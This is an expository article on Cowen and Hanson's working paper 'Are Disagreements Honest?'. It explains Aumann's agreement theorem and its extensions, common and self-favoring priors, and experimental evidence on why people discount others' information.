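# Cowen and Hanson's "Are Disagreements Honest?" and the puzzle of persistent disagreement

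## The agreement theorem and the puzzle it creates

*Are Disagreements Honest?* is a working paper by Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, two economists at George Mason University. They first drafted it in 2001, and the last known version is dated August 2004. Its subject is the apparent conflict between everyday disagreement and a theorem that the game theorist Robert Aumann published in 1976. Under the theorem, two people who reason correctly and start from the same assumptions cannot keep disagreeing once both are fully aware of the disagreement. Yet almost any two people can quickly find something to disagree about, often while each grants that the other is able and sincere, and talking rarely settles the matter. Drawing on Aumann's theorem and some twenty-five years of work extending it, Cowen and Hanson tentatively concluded that most disagreements are dishonest, in a special sense of the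 word that doesn't require lying.

### Priors, partitions and common knowledge

Economists usually represent beliefs as probabilities. For a question such as who committed a crime, a state of the world is one complete way the world might be in the respects that bear on the question. A person's prior is the set of probabilities they would assign to all the states before having any information. When information rules out some states, a Bayesian conditions on it by dropping those states and scaling up the probabilities of the rest in proportion until they sum to one. The resulting probabilities are the person's posterior.

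Theorists describe what a person might learn with an information partition, which divides the states into cells that do not overlap. The person learns only which cell contains the true state. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2015) gives an example in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*. A stranger is equally likely to be an old man, an old woman, a young man or a young woman. Alice learns the stranger's sex and Bob learns the stranger's age. If the stranger is a woman, Alice assigns a probability of 1 to the stranger being a woman, while Bob assigns 1/2. They have a common prior, so their probabilities differ only because they have learned different things.

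The theorem also depends on common knowledge, which is much stronger than knowledge. A fact is common knowledge between two people when both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Aaronson explains the difference with a puzzle about muddy children. Two children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not her own. Both know that somebody is muddy, but neither can be sure the other knows it, because if her own forehead is clean, the other child sees no mud. A teacher then announces that at least one of them is muddy. Both children already knew this, but now it is common knowledge. When both then admit that they cannot tell whether their own forehead is muddy, each can work out that it is, since a child who saw a clean forehead would have known at once that her own was muddy.

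Aumann (1976) formalized this endless chain in *Agreeing to Disagree*. The construction starts with the cell of Alice's partition that contains the true state. It adds every cell of Bob's that overlaps that cell, then every cell of Alice's that overlaps the enlarged set, and so on until there are no new states to add. The result, which we can call the common set, contains every state that Alice thinks possible, or thinks that Bob may think possible, and so on. An event is common knowledge exactly when it occurs in every state of the common set.

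### The theorem and its proof

If Alice and Bob have a common prior, and the probability each now gives to some event is common knowledge between them, then the two probabilities are the same. Aumann summarized this by saying that people with the same priors "cannot agree to disagree".

To prove the theorem, let *q*₁ be Alice's posterior for the event. Because this is common knowledge, it is her posterior everywhere in the common set, which consists of whole cells of her partition. Within each of those cells, the event takes up the same fraction, *q*₁, of the cell's prior probability. The event must therefore take up the fraction *q*₁ of the common set as a whole, since an average of equal numbers is that same number. In symbols, *q*₁ = *p*(event | common set), where *p* is the prior. The same argument applies to Bob. His cells divide the common set differently, but his posterior *q*₂ is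 also constant across it, so *q*₂ = *p*(event | common set) as well, and therefore *q*₁ = *q*₂.

Aumann called the result mathematically trivial once one has the framework, and published it "with some diffidence". The theorem is odd because it holds even if Alice has no idea what Bob saw or why he thinks as he does.

The theorem requires the posteriors to be common knowledge. Aumann gave an example in which two people know each other's posteriors and still disagree. There are four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4, and the event is that the state is 1 or 4. Alice learns only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and Bob learns only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or is 4. Suppose the true state is 1. Alice then has two possible states left, one of which belongs to the event, so her posterior is 1/2. Bob has three left, one of which belongs to the event, so his is 1/3.

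Alice and Bob each know the other's posterior. Bob knows Alice's because it is 1/2 in every state. Alice knows Bob's because she knows that the state is 1 or 2, and his is 1/3 in both. But Bob does not know that Alice knows his posterior. For all he knows, the state is 3, in which case Alice would know only that it was 3 or 4 and could not tell whether his posterior was 1/3 or, in state 4, 1. The common set here includes all four states, and Bob's posterior is not constant across it, so the proof does not apply.

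Alice and Bob now announce their posteriors in turn. Alice says 1/2, and Bob learns nothing because she would have said this in every state. Bob says 1/3, which publicly rules out state 4, where he would have said 1. Alice had already ruled out state 4, so she says 1/2 again. This time her answer is informative, because in state 3 Bob's announcement would have narrowed her cell from {3, 4} to {3}, which lies outside the event, and she would have said 0. Bob can therefore rule out state 3, which leaves states 1 and 2, and he moves to 1/2. They now agree without having told each other their evidence.

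### How far the result stretches

Aumann expected such exchanges to generally end in agreement. He considered a coin of unknown bias, where two people, Alice and Bob, start by treating every possible bias as equally likely. Alice tosses it once, gets heads, and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. Bob tosses it once, gets tails, and puts the chance at 1/3. If each knows that the other tossed it once, both will move to 1/2 after sharing their estimates. But Alice would also say 2/3 after three heads and a tail, and Bob would also say 1/3 after a head and three tails. If neither knows how many times the other tossed the coin, each may at first favor their own estimate, and they will need more rounds of exchange.

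John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that the rounds end whenever the number of states is finite. Aaronson explains that as long as the two opinions differ, some further announcement must split a cell in one person's partition. A Bayesian forgets nothing, so split cells never rejoin, and a finite set of states allows only finitely many splits. But the proof sets no useful limit on how long this takes, and it assumes that no new private information arrives during the exchange.

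Dov Monderer and Dov Samet (1989) weakened the requirement of common knowledge by replacing knowledge with belief of probability at least *p*. Both people must be at least that confident of something, at least that confident that both are, and so on. Their posteriors can then differ, but only within a bound that shrinks to zero as *p* approaches one. This rules out many everyday excuses for disagreement. Cowen and Hanson imagine two witnesses, John and Mary, who glimpse a car speeding away and compare estimates of its age. Mary may suspect that she misheard John or that he is joking. Her estimate should then be an average of what she would think if her suspicion were true and what she would think if it were false, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, so a small suspicion cannot justify a large, lasting difference.

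Real conversations seldom reach a point where everyone is sure that nobody will change their estimate again, so any theorem about that point is hard to test. Hanson (2002), in *Disagreement is unpredictable*, proved a result that applies mid-conversation. Let *X* be John's present estimate of the car's age, and let *Z* be his present expectation of the estimate Mary will give later. Suppose that John reliably tells Mary, before she gives her estimate, whether he expects it to be higher than his. With a common prior, *Z* must equal *X*. Over the common set, *X* and *Z* both average to the car's average age, so their difference averages to zero. If it is common knowledge that the difference is never negative, it can only average to zero by being zero everywhere. The result holds even if Mary learns something new in the meantime. Hanson calls what this rules out "foresee to disagree" in *Rationality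 Requires Common Priors*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias.

The prediction looks strange in a numerical example. In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2004), Aaronson has Bob put the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice reply that she puts it at 90%. Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90%, on average. It might be 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows, but she should have no idea whether it will be above or below her own. Anyone who has argued with a friend would expect Bob to move only to 10% or 15%. People who disagree can nearly always predict in which direction the other person's next opinion will differ from their own, and this is probably the clearest mismatch between the theory and ordinary behaviour.

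Aaronson began with the conjecture that honest people might fail to agree simply because the conversation would take too long, but he ended up refuting it. He asked how many messages two people with a common prior must exchange before their estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1 lie within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. The answer is on the order of 1/(δε²), even if each message is only two bits long. For a fixed δ, the conversation therefore needs on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each person knows. By contrast, computing an arbitrary function of everything the two jointly know, even approximately, would generally require a conversation that grows with the amount they know.

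The unpredictability result helps to explain why. After Alice announces her estimate, Bob's next estimate equals hers on average, so the average of his squared estimate exceeds the average of hers by the average squared gap between them. As long as the gap exceeds ε with probability at least δ, each message raises the average square by at least δε². The square of a number between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 1, so this can continue for only about 1/(δε²) messages. With a tolerance (ε) of 0.1 and a one-in-ten chance of failure (δ), that is roughly a thousand short messages. Aaronson also showed that agents with limited computing power could imitate the procedure well enough that no outsider could tell them from perfect Bayesians. He acknowledges that his method is far too slow to use, but its running time does not grow with the amount the agents know.

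### People who cannot do the sums

Limited computing power raises a larger doubt about the approach. If a state of the world consists of 10,000 yes-or-no facts, a prior has to cover 2 to the power of 10,000 states, and nobody can update a prior that large. Real people know different things and reason badly, and perhaps the two together can sustain disagreements that different information alone cannot. Hanson took up this possibility in his doctoral thesis, *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*, and published the result separately as *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?* (2003).

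A Bayesian wannabe is someone who would like to be a Bayesian but cannot manage the computation. Each of her estimates equals the one a perfect Bayesian would make with the same information, plus an error. Hanson allows almost any kind of error. The errors can vary from state to state, and her estimates can be inconsistent with each other. For example, her estimate of a total may differ from the sum of her estimates of its parts.

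Bayesian wannabes can clearly agree to disagree if their priors differ, and it seems they can also do so through errors alone. In Hanson's example, two people valuing a gold coin agree on its height, its radius and the price of gold, but one takes π to be 3.14 and the other uses 22/7. Each knows the other's method, and neither wants to calculate further. Given Aumann's theorem, they cannot agree to disagree through different information alone. Hanson asked whether a mix of information and error could produce a disagreement that does not reduce to one like the dispute over π.

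His answer depends on average error, which the thesis calls average bias. This is the average of the errors the agent would make across a set of states, weighted by each state's prior probability. The relevant set is roughly the states in which the two people openly disagree.

Suppose it is common knowledge that John's estimate of the car's age is at least three years higher than Mary's. If both were perfect Bayesians, their estimates would have the same average over the common set, by the reasoning in Aumann's proof. But John's actual estimate is at least three years higher throughout that set. The difference can only come from their errors, so John's average error must be at least three years higher than Mary's. This is the main calculation Hanson asks of his agents, and he calls an agent who keeps her estimates consistent with it "savvy".

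The other requirement concerns how people judge their own accuracy. Someone who thought her estimates were two years too high on average would do better to subtract two years, and Hanson proves that the adjustment that minimises expected squared error brings average error to zero. So a person who wants to be accurate, and has corrected her estimates as well as she can, should expect her own average error to be about zero.

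John and Mary each put their own average error at zero, so John must conclude that Mary's estimates run at least three years low, and Mary must conclude that John's run at least three years high. They can therefore agree to disagree about the car only if they also agree to disagree about John's average error. Hanson's full theorem replaces each exact assumption with an approximate one, using eight adjustable parameters. As the assumptions loosen, the theorem guarantees a smaller disagreement about average error.

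Private information cannot help John and Mary with this further dispute, because it is over a computation. Evidence is useful because it indicates which state is true, but an agent's average error is the same whichever state is true. It is a single number, fixed by the prior and by how the agent would reason across all the states. John's better view of the car therefore does not help him estimate it, just as looking at the coin would not improve his value for π. Facts about the two people, such as which of them is short-sighted, are also part of the state, so the average already takes them into account.

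Hanson's result implies less about real people than one might like. He showed that an open disagreement about facts entails a disagreement about computation, but not that disagreements about computation are irrational. He leaves that question open in his thesis, where he notes that a method of calculating may suit one agent's hardware and not another's. Cowen and Hanson therefore state the result as a conditional: if wannabes would not agree to disagree about a quantity that is the same in every state, they cannot agree to disagree about any matter of fact.

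Cowen and Hanson offer an informal argument to close the gap. A person's opinion depends partly on accidents of mental context, such as recent thoughts or a habitual style of analysis. Someone who does not know which context is most reliable should want to average over many, and another person's opinion is a sample from a different one. This is sensible advice, but it is not part of the theorem. John and Mary also cannot learn from the theorem which of them is biased or how far either should move. The theorem covers only people who want to reason as Bayesians, share a prior, have thought about their own average error, and roughly agree that all this is true of them both. Many people in an argument have never considered their average error.

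### The common prior

Cowen and Hanson think that one of Aumann's assumptions, the common prior, makes a big difference. In the last step of the proof, Alice's and Bob's posteriors both equal the probability of the event given the common set, and they match because Alice and Bob calculate that probability from the same prior. If their priors differ, they calculate two probabilities, which need not be equal. In the extreme case, Alice and Bob have different priors but exactly the same evidence, so they have no information to exchange and can disagree forever without either making a mistake in conditioning. The result is lost when priors differ greatly, but Ziv Hellman showed in 2013 that nearly common priors still give nearly equal posteriors.

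Sharing a prior is not quite enough either. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2014), identified four assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but his one-sentence statement of the theorem omits. It must be common knowledge which prior people share, that each person updates by conditioning, that anyone who knows something knows that she knows it, and that people update only on truths. Lederman built counterexamples by weakening each assumption in turn. In them, two people share a prior and reason properly but still agree to disagree, because some of these facts are not common knowledge between them. The usual argument for common priors is that rational people with the same evidence should believe the same things. Lederman points out that this supports everyone's having the same prior, but not everyone's knowing which prior it is.

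Aumann recognized that his theorem depended heavily on the assumption of a common prior. He took it from the economist John Harsanyi, who held that rational people's probabilities should differ only where their information does. Aumann remarked that the theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi's view, since many people respect each other and still disagree heartily. He did not think the evidence conclusive, because people who respect each other's intelligence may still suspect each other of systematic bias. Whether rationality requires a common prior is still disputed. Cowen and Hanson tried to avoid the dispute by asking which differences in priors people will excuse in one another.

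## Cowen and Hanson's argument that most disagreement is dishonest

Cowen and Hanson circulated an intermediate draft of "Are Disagreements Honest?" under a different title in 2002. No journal seems to have published the paper. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, posted the abstract in October 2007 without naming a journal, and an online bibliography still lists the paper as a 2004 report.

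Cowen and Hanson ask about honesty because they then need to know only which differences in priors people think are rational, not which ones actually are. They call a disagreement dishonest when it arises mainly because the disputants systematically break the standards of rationality that they profess and hold up for others. A person can do this while believing everything they say, and Cowen and Hanson think people usually do it through self-deception.

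### From a speeding car to self-favoring priors

Cowen and Hanson start from everyday observations, though they are not certain of all of them. People often back down when they notice they have contradicted themselves, but disagreeing with others rarely embarrasses them. People with high IQs contradict themselves less but seem to disagree with others as much as anyone does. If anything, people look down on those who agree too easily. Disputes are especially common over politics, morality, religion and who is better at what, and long discussions of these subjects often leave people further apart. People are also keener to talk than to listen, which is odd if the point of talking is to collect information.

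John and Mary, the two witnesses to the speeding car, have different first impressions. John thinks he saw an old tan Ford, and Mary thinks she saw a newer brown Chevy. Both know that first impressions can be wrong, and Mary has no good reason to give hers more weight just because it is hers. If she has perfect eyesight and John is nearsighted, both should give her glimpse more weight. If they don't know who sees better, they should pool what they know about that too, such as who wears glasses. In real arguments, people tend to dismiss their opponents as less able, yet they don't defer to people who are plainly as able as they are or more so.

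The argument still holds if John and Mary are irrational in many ways, as long as some part of each of them is rational. Cowen and Hanson compare such a person to a company with many irrational employees and a truth-seeking Bayesian as chief executive. The chief executive treats the employees' reports as data and tries to correct for their biases. Many of these corrections will be wrong, but two companies run this way should still not agree to disagree in their official statements.

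Cowen and Hanson reject the explanation that people who disagree are lying, because most people have a strong impression that they mean what they say, and it is hard to see how they could be so mistaken about it. People exaggerate in debates and accuse their opponents of insincerity, but they seldom admit to being insincere themselves. Another possible explanation is that people don't know the theory, which is recent and technical. But disagreement does not fade among those who learn it. Cowen and Hanson say that almost any two such people could name many lasting disagreements on matters of fact. This evidence is informal and concerns a small group, some of whom may have understood the theory and rejected the common prior.

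That leaves differences in priors. Cowen and Hanson reckon that the topics on which people can form opinions far outnumber the bits in human DNA, so nobody is born with a detailed opinion on every topic. But people could easily start life with one general belief, that they are better informed than others and better at resisting bias. If they hold this belief without evidence, it is a self-favoring prior. Their opinions on particular topics then depend partly on chance, such as their mood when they first met the topic, how someone framed it for them, and what else was on their mind. Two people who met a topic in different circumstances will start with different opinions, and the self-favoring prior will give each a reason to discount the other's. This can happen with every new topic, so a single general belief can produce any number of separate disagreements.

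Such a belief can also be useful. Salesmen sell more when they believe in the product, and scientists who overrate their projects may work harder on them. Academics whom Cowen and Hanson questioned informally said that trying to disagree less would feel dishonest, destroy their identity, or risk paralyzing self-doubt. People benefit more when they don't notice their bias, and it is easy to miss. If John is asked why he thinks well of himself, he will mention a project that went well. A contradiction is hard to deny once someone has pointed it out, but he can always blame a disagreement on the other person. Cowen and Hanson suspect, however, that disagreement has a deeper cause than self-deception. Academics who accept that disagreement is irrational go on disagreeing, which suggests to Cowen and Hanson that most people are fundamentally content not to be truth-seekers.

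### Standards and complaints

None of this makes people dishonest unless they also disapprove of self-favoring priors. Hardly anyone has a declared view about priors, so Cowen and Hanson infer people's standards from their complaints. People complain when someone makes inconsistent statements or ignores relevant information. They complain perhaps even more about self-serving opinions, such as those of a school administrator who favors his own son for an award, a judge who stays on a case in which he has an interest, or a manager who trusts his own judgment on an engineering decision over that of better-qualified subordinates. The critics usually accept that these people are sincere, but object that they believe flattering things without enough reason. Cowen and Hanson conclude that most people condemn self-favoring priors but have them anyway, and so break their own standard.

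This is probably the weakest step in the argument. Most of the examples involve someone ignoring evidence, such as the judge's known stake or the subordinates' better qualifications. We can criticize the manager for overlooking those qualifications without having any view on what he should have believed beforehand.

A self-favoring prior would also produce complaints of this kind by itself. If John is convinced from the start that he reasons better than Mary, he will think her high opinion of herself is mistaken, and may well say so. He is then disagreeing with her about who reasons better, and need not be holding her to a rule that he breaks. This objection is weaker when the complaint comes from a bystander. A newspaper reader who has never met the judge gains nothing by complaining about him, and seems to be applying a general rule.

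The argument also infers what particular disputants profess from what people in general condemn, but disputants break their own standard only if they both condemn self-favoring beliefs and hold them. People also profess more than one standard. Cowen and Hanson themselves observe that people shame those who lack "the courage of their convictions", so someone who stands firm against an equally able opponent may be breaking one popular rule and keeping another. It would help to ask people how they judge self-favoring beliefs in others and then measure how the same people weigh their own opinions, but Cowen and Hanson offer no such data.

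Cowen and Hanson allow an exception. Anyone who accepts self-favoring priors as rational, and stops criticizing other people for beliefs that come from such priors, can go on disagreeing without being dishonest in their sense. How much criticism that person would have to give up depends on what the usual complaints are about. If most are really about ignored evidence, the person could keep nearly all of them.

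The word "dishonest" is also open to question. Early in the paper, Cowen and Hanson say that people ordinarily consider a disagreement honest when the disputants respect each other's abilities and take each other's stated opinions to be sincere best estimates. The agreement results are a problem for honest disagreement in that sense. But the conclusion that most disagreement is dishonest depends on a second sense, in which people are dishonest if they break their own standards. A reader who confuses the two will think Cowen and Hanson are accusing people of insincerity, which they expressly deny. "Hypocritical", which they also use, would be closer, although it still suggests more awareness than self-deceived people have. "Dishonest" best suits the few who have understood the argument, accepted it and carried on as before.

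### How rare are meta-rational people?

Cowen and Hanson call people meta-rational if they are honest truth-seekers who act as if they understand the theory of disagreement and keep to the standards that most people uphold. Two meta-rational people who recognized each other as such would have no self-favoring disagreements, though they might still differ over things like values. If meta-rational people were common, there should be many such pairs. Cowen and Hanson know of none, apart from some cult-like or fan-like relationships in which the agreement has an obvious alternative explanation.

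Cowen and Hanson roughly estimate how many pairs of meta-rational people should have recognized each other. Suppose that a fraction *f* of *N* people are meta-rational, that each person has *C* long conversations with randomly chosen people, and that one such conversation is enough for two meta-rational people to recognize each other. Each of the *fN* meta-rational people then has an average of *fC* long conversations with other meta-rational people. Multiplying *fN* by *fC* counts every pair twice, so the expected number of pairs is *f*²*CN*/2. With two billion people, one in 10,000 of them meta-rational, and 100 long conversations each, there should be 1,000 pairs in the world. With two million academics, the same fraction, and 1,000 conversations each, there should be 10 pairs in academia.

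Cowen and Hanson infer from the missing pairs that only a tiny fraction of people can be meta-rational. But they might well not have heard of these pairs even if they existed. A thousand pairs is 2,000 people, or one person in a million, and ten pairs of academics is 20 people, or one academic in 100,000. Suppose that Cowen and Hanson together knew 2,000 academics well enough to tell whether they belonged to such a pair. On average, only 0.02 of these acquaintances would, so the two would almost certainly know of none unless such pairs advertised themselves. On the same assumptions, about one academic in 1,400 would have to be meta-rational before they could expect to know even one member of a pair. The missing pairs are therefore fair evidence that meta-rational people are rarer than about one in a thousand, but poor evidence of how much rarer.

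The number of pairs depends on the square of *f*, so a fraction ten times smaller gives one hundredth as many pairs. At one in 100,000, there would be 10 pairs in the world and 0.1 in academia, which most likely means none there. There would still be 20,000 meta-rational people, but nearly all of them would never have a long conversation with another meta-rational person. Cowen and Hanson point out that meta-rational people who preferred each other's company would form far more pairs than random mixing gives, but they would have to be able to recognize each other.

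### Recognizing a rational conversation

Cowen and Hanson think that meta-rational people could be recognized by how they talk. Two people who knew each other to be meta-rational would exchange opinions in the unpredictable way that Hanson's result requires, which ordinary people don't do when they argue.

The economist Herakles Polemarchakis, who had proved with John Geanakoplos that such exchanges must end in agreement, later wrote in *Rational Dialogs* (2016) that eventual consensus is the only property of a rational dialogue. In a 2022 version, he showed that any two finite sequences of opinions can come from a conversation between Bayesians with a common prior, provided that the sequences are equally long and end in the same number. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, proved a similar result for a single sequence in which two people speak in turn. The exception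 is that if someone gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, the other person must agree at once, because certainty amounts to claiming a proof.

Their proof works backwards from the end of the conversation. To build one in which John says 1/4, Mary answers 3/4, and John then agrees with her, it starts with two states, weighted 3/4 and 1/4. The event is true only in the first, so both people would say 3/4. The proof then adds a third state of weight 2, in which the event is false. Mary can tell this state from the other two, but John can't. John divides 3/4 by the total weight of 3 and says 1/4. Mary knows that the third state is not the true one, so she says 3/4. She would have said 0 in the third state, so John can rule it out, and he moves to 3/4. Adding more states in a similar way adds earlier opinions to the conversation. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis construct a conversation in which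 two people agree on 1/4 for two rounds and then suddenly both move to 3/4.

No finite transcript can prove that two people are not Bayesians with a common prior, unless one of them refuses to accept the other's certainty. Di Tillio, Lehrer and Samet (2022), in *Monologues, dialogues and common priors*, give a criterion for detecting the lack of a common prior from a dialogue's transcript alone, but it limits how opinions can vary over an infinite dialogue, and real dialogues are finite. The participants know more than someone who only reads the transcript, since each has private evidence. But they cannot write down all the states and their prior probabilities either, so in practice they are not much better able to tell whether they lack a common prior.

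The claim that meta-rational people could recognize each other still holds statistically. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis tailor the prior to a single transcript, but the transcript can be unlikely even under that prior. Their conversation that jumps from 1/4 to 3/4 has only about a 7% chance of happening. Hanson's result concerns averages, so a single stubborn conversation shows little. But if Mary announces on topic after topic that John's opinion will stay on the same side of hers, and she is nearly always right, it soon becomes very hard to believe that they share a prior and are using it properly. Recognition would therefore take many exchanges, probably on many topics. Fewer of a person's conversations would be long enough, so *C* would be smaller and the missing pairs would be even weaker evidence.

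### Do people favor themselves?

Cowen and Hanson cite two surveys, one in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and another in which almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. The 94% figure apparently comes from a 1977 survey at the University of Nebraska. *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a survey of how faculty rated their own teaching. Many of those sociologists must be wrong, but hoping for a great career is different from believing that one reasons better than other people.

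A later meta-analysis by Zell and colleagues combined 291 samples from 124 published articles, with more than 950,000 participants. On average, people rated themselves 0.78 standard deviations above their average peer, a large effect. They also seem to believe these ratings, since people will bet money on outperforming others. But the effect was weaker for abilities (0.51), which include reasoning well, than for personality traits (0.89). The estimate for abilities fell to 0.09 when the researchers assumed severe publication bias.

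The effect also depends on how hard the ability is. In seven samples that allowed a direct comparison, people rated themselves 1.10 standard deviations above average at easy things and 0.52 below average at hard ones. Zell and colleagues attribute this to egocentrism, meaning that people think about how well they do something and neglect how well others do it. The difference between easy and hard abilities counts against the idea that people have a general, built-in belief in their own superiority, although they may not think of judging politics or morality as hard.

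For Cowen and Hanson's purposes, a high opinion of oneself matters only if it leads people to discount what others tell them. They cite a laboratory experiment by Hanson and William Nelson as evidence that people can publicly predict the direction of each other's opinions, but they give neither its design nor its numbers, and list it as an unpublished manuscript. Andreoni and Mylovanov ran another experiment, reported in *Diverging Opinions* (2012), and found that people discounted information that reached them through others' actions, but not information they saw directly. They suggested that people are too skeptical of each other's skill at making decisions, which is close to the explanation that people have self-favoring priors.

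Minson (2011) points instead to naive realism, the tendency to assume that one sees things as they are. People who assume this will blame a disagreement on some fault in the other person, and will do so more as the disagreement grows. But estimates that are further apart are also more likely to fall on opposite sides of the truth, which is when averaging them helps most.

In *Not Learning from Others*, Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2026) used a task that required almost no skill. Participants guessed how many of the 20 balls in an urn were red, based on two sets of random draws. In the first experiment, with 500 people in Chennai, India, each person made both sets of draws in one round, and in other rounds made one set while a partner made the other. Partners could talk face to face, and they split the payment for accuracy, so neither had a reason to mislead the other. People's final private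 guesses responded 54% less to a partner's draws than to a second set of their own.

Bad communication was not the cause. When the experimenter told people exactly what their partner had drawn, before any discussion, they responded 86% less than to their own draws. When the experimenter passed on the partner's guess instead, they responded 85% less. Someone who doubted their partner's judgment should have discounted the guess more, since a count of balls involves no judgment, although both figures were so high that there was little room for a difference. In a second experiment, with 292 people, participants sat beside their partner and watched the draws themselves, but still responded 41% less to them than to their own.

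The third experiment, run online with 4,489 people in the United States and Britain, found a smaller discount of 17%. Doubling the stakes made no difference, and neither did telling people that their partner would not be guessing, which should have removed any sense of competition. When participants had to click a button to make their own draws, they discounted their partner's by 17% to 19%. The discount fell to 4% when every draw simply appeared on the screen with a label for whose it was. That 4% was not statistically significant, although a more detailed model of the same data still showed some discounting. Afterwards, 77% of participants said they had treated both sets of draws the same, but those people had responded 15% less to their partner's draws than to their own.

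The size of the discount also varies. In *Learning in the Household*, a companion study of married couples, Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2021) found that men responded less than half as much to information their wives had discovered as to information they had discovered themselves, while women treated their husbands' information like their own. Both men and women heavily discounted information from strangers.

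People discount each other even when they have no reason to think themselves more able, apparently because information they had to act to get makes a stronger impression on them. When skill matters, as it does in most real arguments, they may discount others further because they overrate themselves. The urn experiments fit Cowen and Hanson's charge of dishonesty better than their explanation of it. Participants who said they had treated both sets alike professed a standard and broke it without noticing, but they did not need a self-favoring prior to do so.

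The size of the discount also limits what it can explain. If two people share all their evidence and each gives the other's evidence 17% less weight than their own, about 17% of the original gap between their estimates will remain. With a discount of 54%, more than half will remain. Such discounting could make many disagreements persist, but it would not make people move further apart as they talk.

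## The case that honest people can go on disagreeing

The simplest defense of ordinary disagreement is to drop the assumption that people share a common prior. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists treat probabilities so differently from tastes. In Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, utilities measure how much a person values each outcome, and probabilities measure how likely she thinks each state is. Savage derived both separately for each person. Yet economists let utilities vary from person to person while nearly always assuming that everyone shares a prior. In a passage that Lederman quotes, Morris suggests that the best argument against this assumption may be one Aumann had considered: that apparently rational people disagree in public all the time.

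Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, doubted that the common prior assumption has a clear meaning. Two people in an argument have beliefs about the topic, beliefs about each other's beliefs, and so on. A theorist can rewrite these as a prior plus information, but the prior then describes a stage that never happened, and Gul thinks assumptions about that stage can't be interpreted. The prior could instead be an opinion people really held before they learned anything, but Gul calls this view distinctively non-Bayesian. Cowen and Hanson reply that every construct we use to explain opinions, including information sets, is counterfactual in the same way.

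Bonanno and Nehring (1996) addressed Gul's worry more directly by restating the common prior as a condition on people's present beliefs. In a related result that Lederman describes, Yossi Feinberg showed that, under certain conditions, a common prior can account for a group's beliefs exactly when the members' present expectations agree on a certain class of quantities. Such agreement roughly means that no outsider can make a sure profit by betting with all of them.

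This gives the assumption a meaning, but it doesn't show that rational people must satisfy it. Cowen and Hanson mention an argument that might. If John thinks there is a 50% chance that the car is a Ford, and Mary thinks there is a 25% chance, a bookmaker can bet on a Ford with Mary and against one with John, and profit either way. Many theorists think an individual who exposes herself to a guaranteed loss is irrational. But here the loss falls on John and Mary as a pair, and each thinks their own bet is fair, so it is hard to see why either should mind unless they pool their money.

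### Are priors like tastes?

The boldest version of the defense is that a prior is no more open to criticism than a taste. On this view, theorists infer a prior from a person's behavior, and anyone who thinks they are criticizing the prior is really criticizing how the person used some evidence. This view has some mathematical support, because expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities. A theorist can therefore raise the probability of a state, lower the utilities in that state to match, and predict the same choices. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson replies that probabilities and utilities still mean different things, since thinking a flood unlikely is different from not caring about floods.

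Cowen and Hanson object that the taste view excuses almost any opinion. Evidence rarely settles a question, so a person with a strange enough prior can reach nearly any conclusion without mishandling the evidence. Anyone who thinks that some opinions are irrational must therefore rule out some priors. This defeats the view that every prior is acceptable, but it leaves many positions between that view and the view that only one is. Following Morris, *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* disputes the idea that "anything can happen" in models without a common prior.

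Cowen and Hanson also point out that we already require a common prior within a single life. When a person learns something, we expect her to condition on it, which means expecting her earlier and later selves to have the same prior. If the reason is that one self directly causes the next, it also applies to parents and their children, and all humans should share a prior because they have a common ancestor. But a better reason may be that a person remembers her earlier opinions and has to live with the choices she based on them. That reason doesn't extend to parents and children, because a newborn has no memory of its parents' opinions.

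Most people think priors can differ at conception. Cowen and Hanson answer that DNA holds too little information to encode most opinions. But a short rule can generate any number of opinions. For example, someone born with a stronger preference for simple explanations would differ from other people on thousands of questions.

Cowen and Hanson's argument against self-favoring priors rests on a principle they call indexical independence. An ordinary description of the world might include John's and Mary's eyesight, education and IQ. An indexical fact is a fact about which of them is "me". Cowen and Hanson argue that, given a full enough ordinary description, indexical facts should not help to predict who is right. John's self-favoring prior breaks this rule because it implies that John reasons better if "me" is John, and that Mary reasons better if "me" is Mary. They allow exceptions, such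 as a man with amnesia who knows only that he is very smart, but think such cases are irrelevant to priors.

The principle seems right, and it rules out trusting your own judgment more just because it is yours. But it doesn't rule out trusting one method over another. If John starts out trusting eyewitnesses over statistics, and Mary does the opposite, each will think the other less reliable. John's prior is consistent with the principle because it favors eyewitnesses whether he turns out to be John or Mary.

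People who explain a disagreement by differing priors may not notice that this explanation still commits them to taking each other's evidence into account. In the standard model everyone knows everyone's prior, so John knows exactly what Mary would estimate if she had his information. Cowen and Hanson infer that he cannot publicly predict whether her next estimate will be above or below that figure. Differing priors can therefore excuse a steady gap between two people's estimates, but they do not excuse ignoring each other's evidence, as many participants in the urn experiments largely did.

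### Where priors come from

If John learned that someone had put a probe in his brain a few minutes ago and changed his prior at random, he would probably want to undo the change. *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson 2006) bases an argument for common priors on this kind of intuition.

In a standard model, nobody can be unsure about anyone's prior, so nobody can ask how likely they were to get a different one. Hanson therefore uses a larger model, in which each state combines an ordinary state of the world with a list of who gets which prior. A person's pre-prior assigns probabilities to these combinations. It represents what she would believe if she did not yet know which prior she or anyone else would get. Different people can have different pre-priors.

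Hanson then requires that a person's prior equal her pre-prior conditioned on the assignment of priors, a requirement he calls pre-rationality. In symbols, *q*ᵢ(*E* | *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ) = *p*ᵢ(*E*), where *q*ᵢ is person *i*'s pre-prior, *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are everyone's priors, and *E* is any ordinary event. The requirement applies to the priors she might have had as well as the one she has.

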